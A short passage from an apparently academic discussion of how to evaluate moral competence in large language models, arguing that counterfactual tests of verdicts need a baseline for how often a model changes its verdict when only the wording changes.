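Sauter and Schirmer cite a related proposal, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which calls for tests that reflect the many moral and non-moral factors on which a moral decision can depend. One such test would change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the flatmate had permission to take the bike, and check whether the verdict changes too. This test still requires verdicts, and interpreting it requires knowing how often they change when the facts stay the same. If a model changes its verdict in 20% of disputes when permission is added and in 18% when the instructions are reworded, there is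 little reason to think that the permission affected its verdicts.
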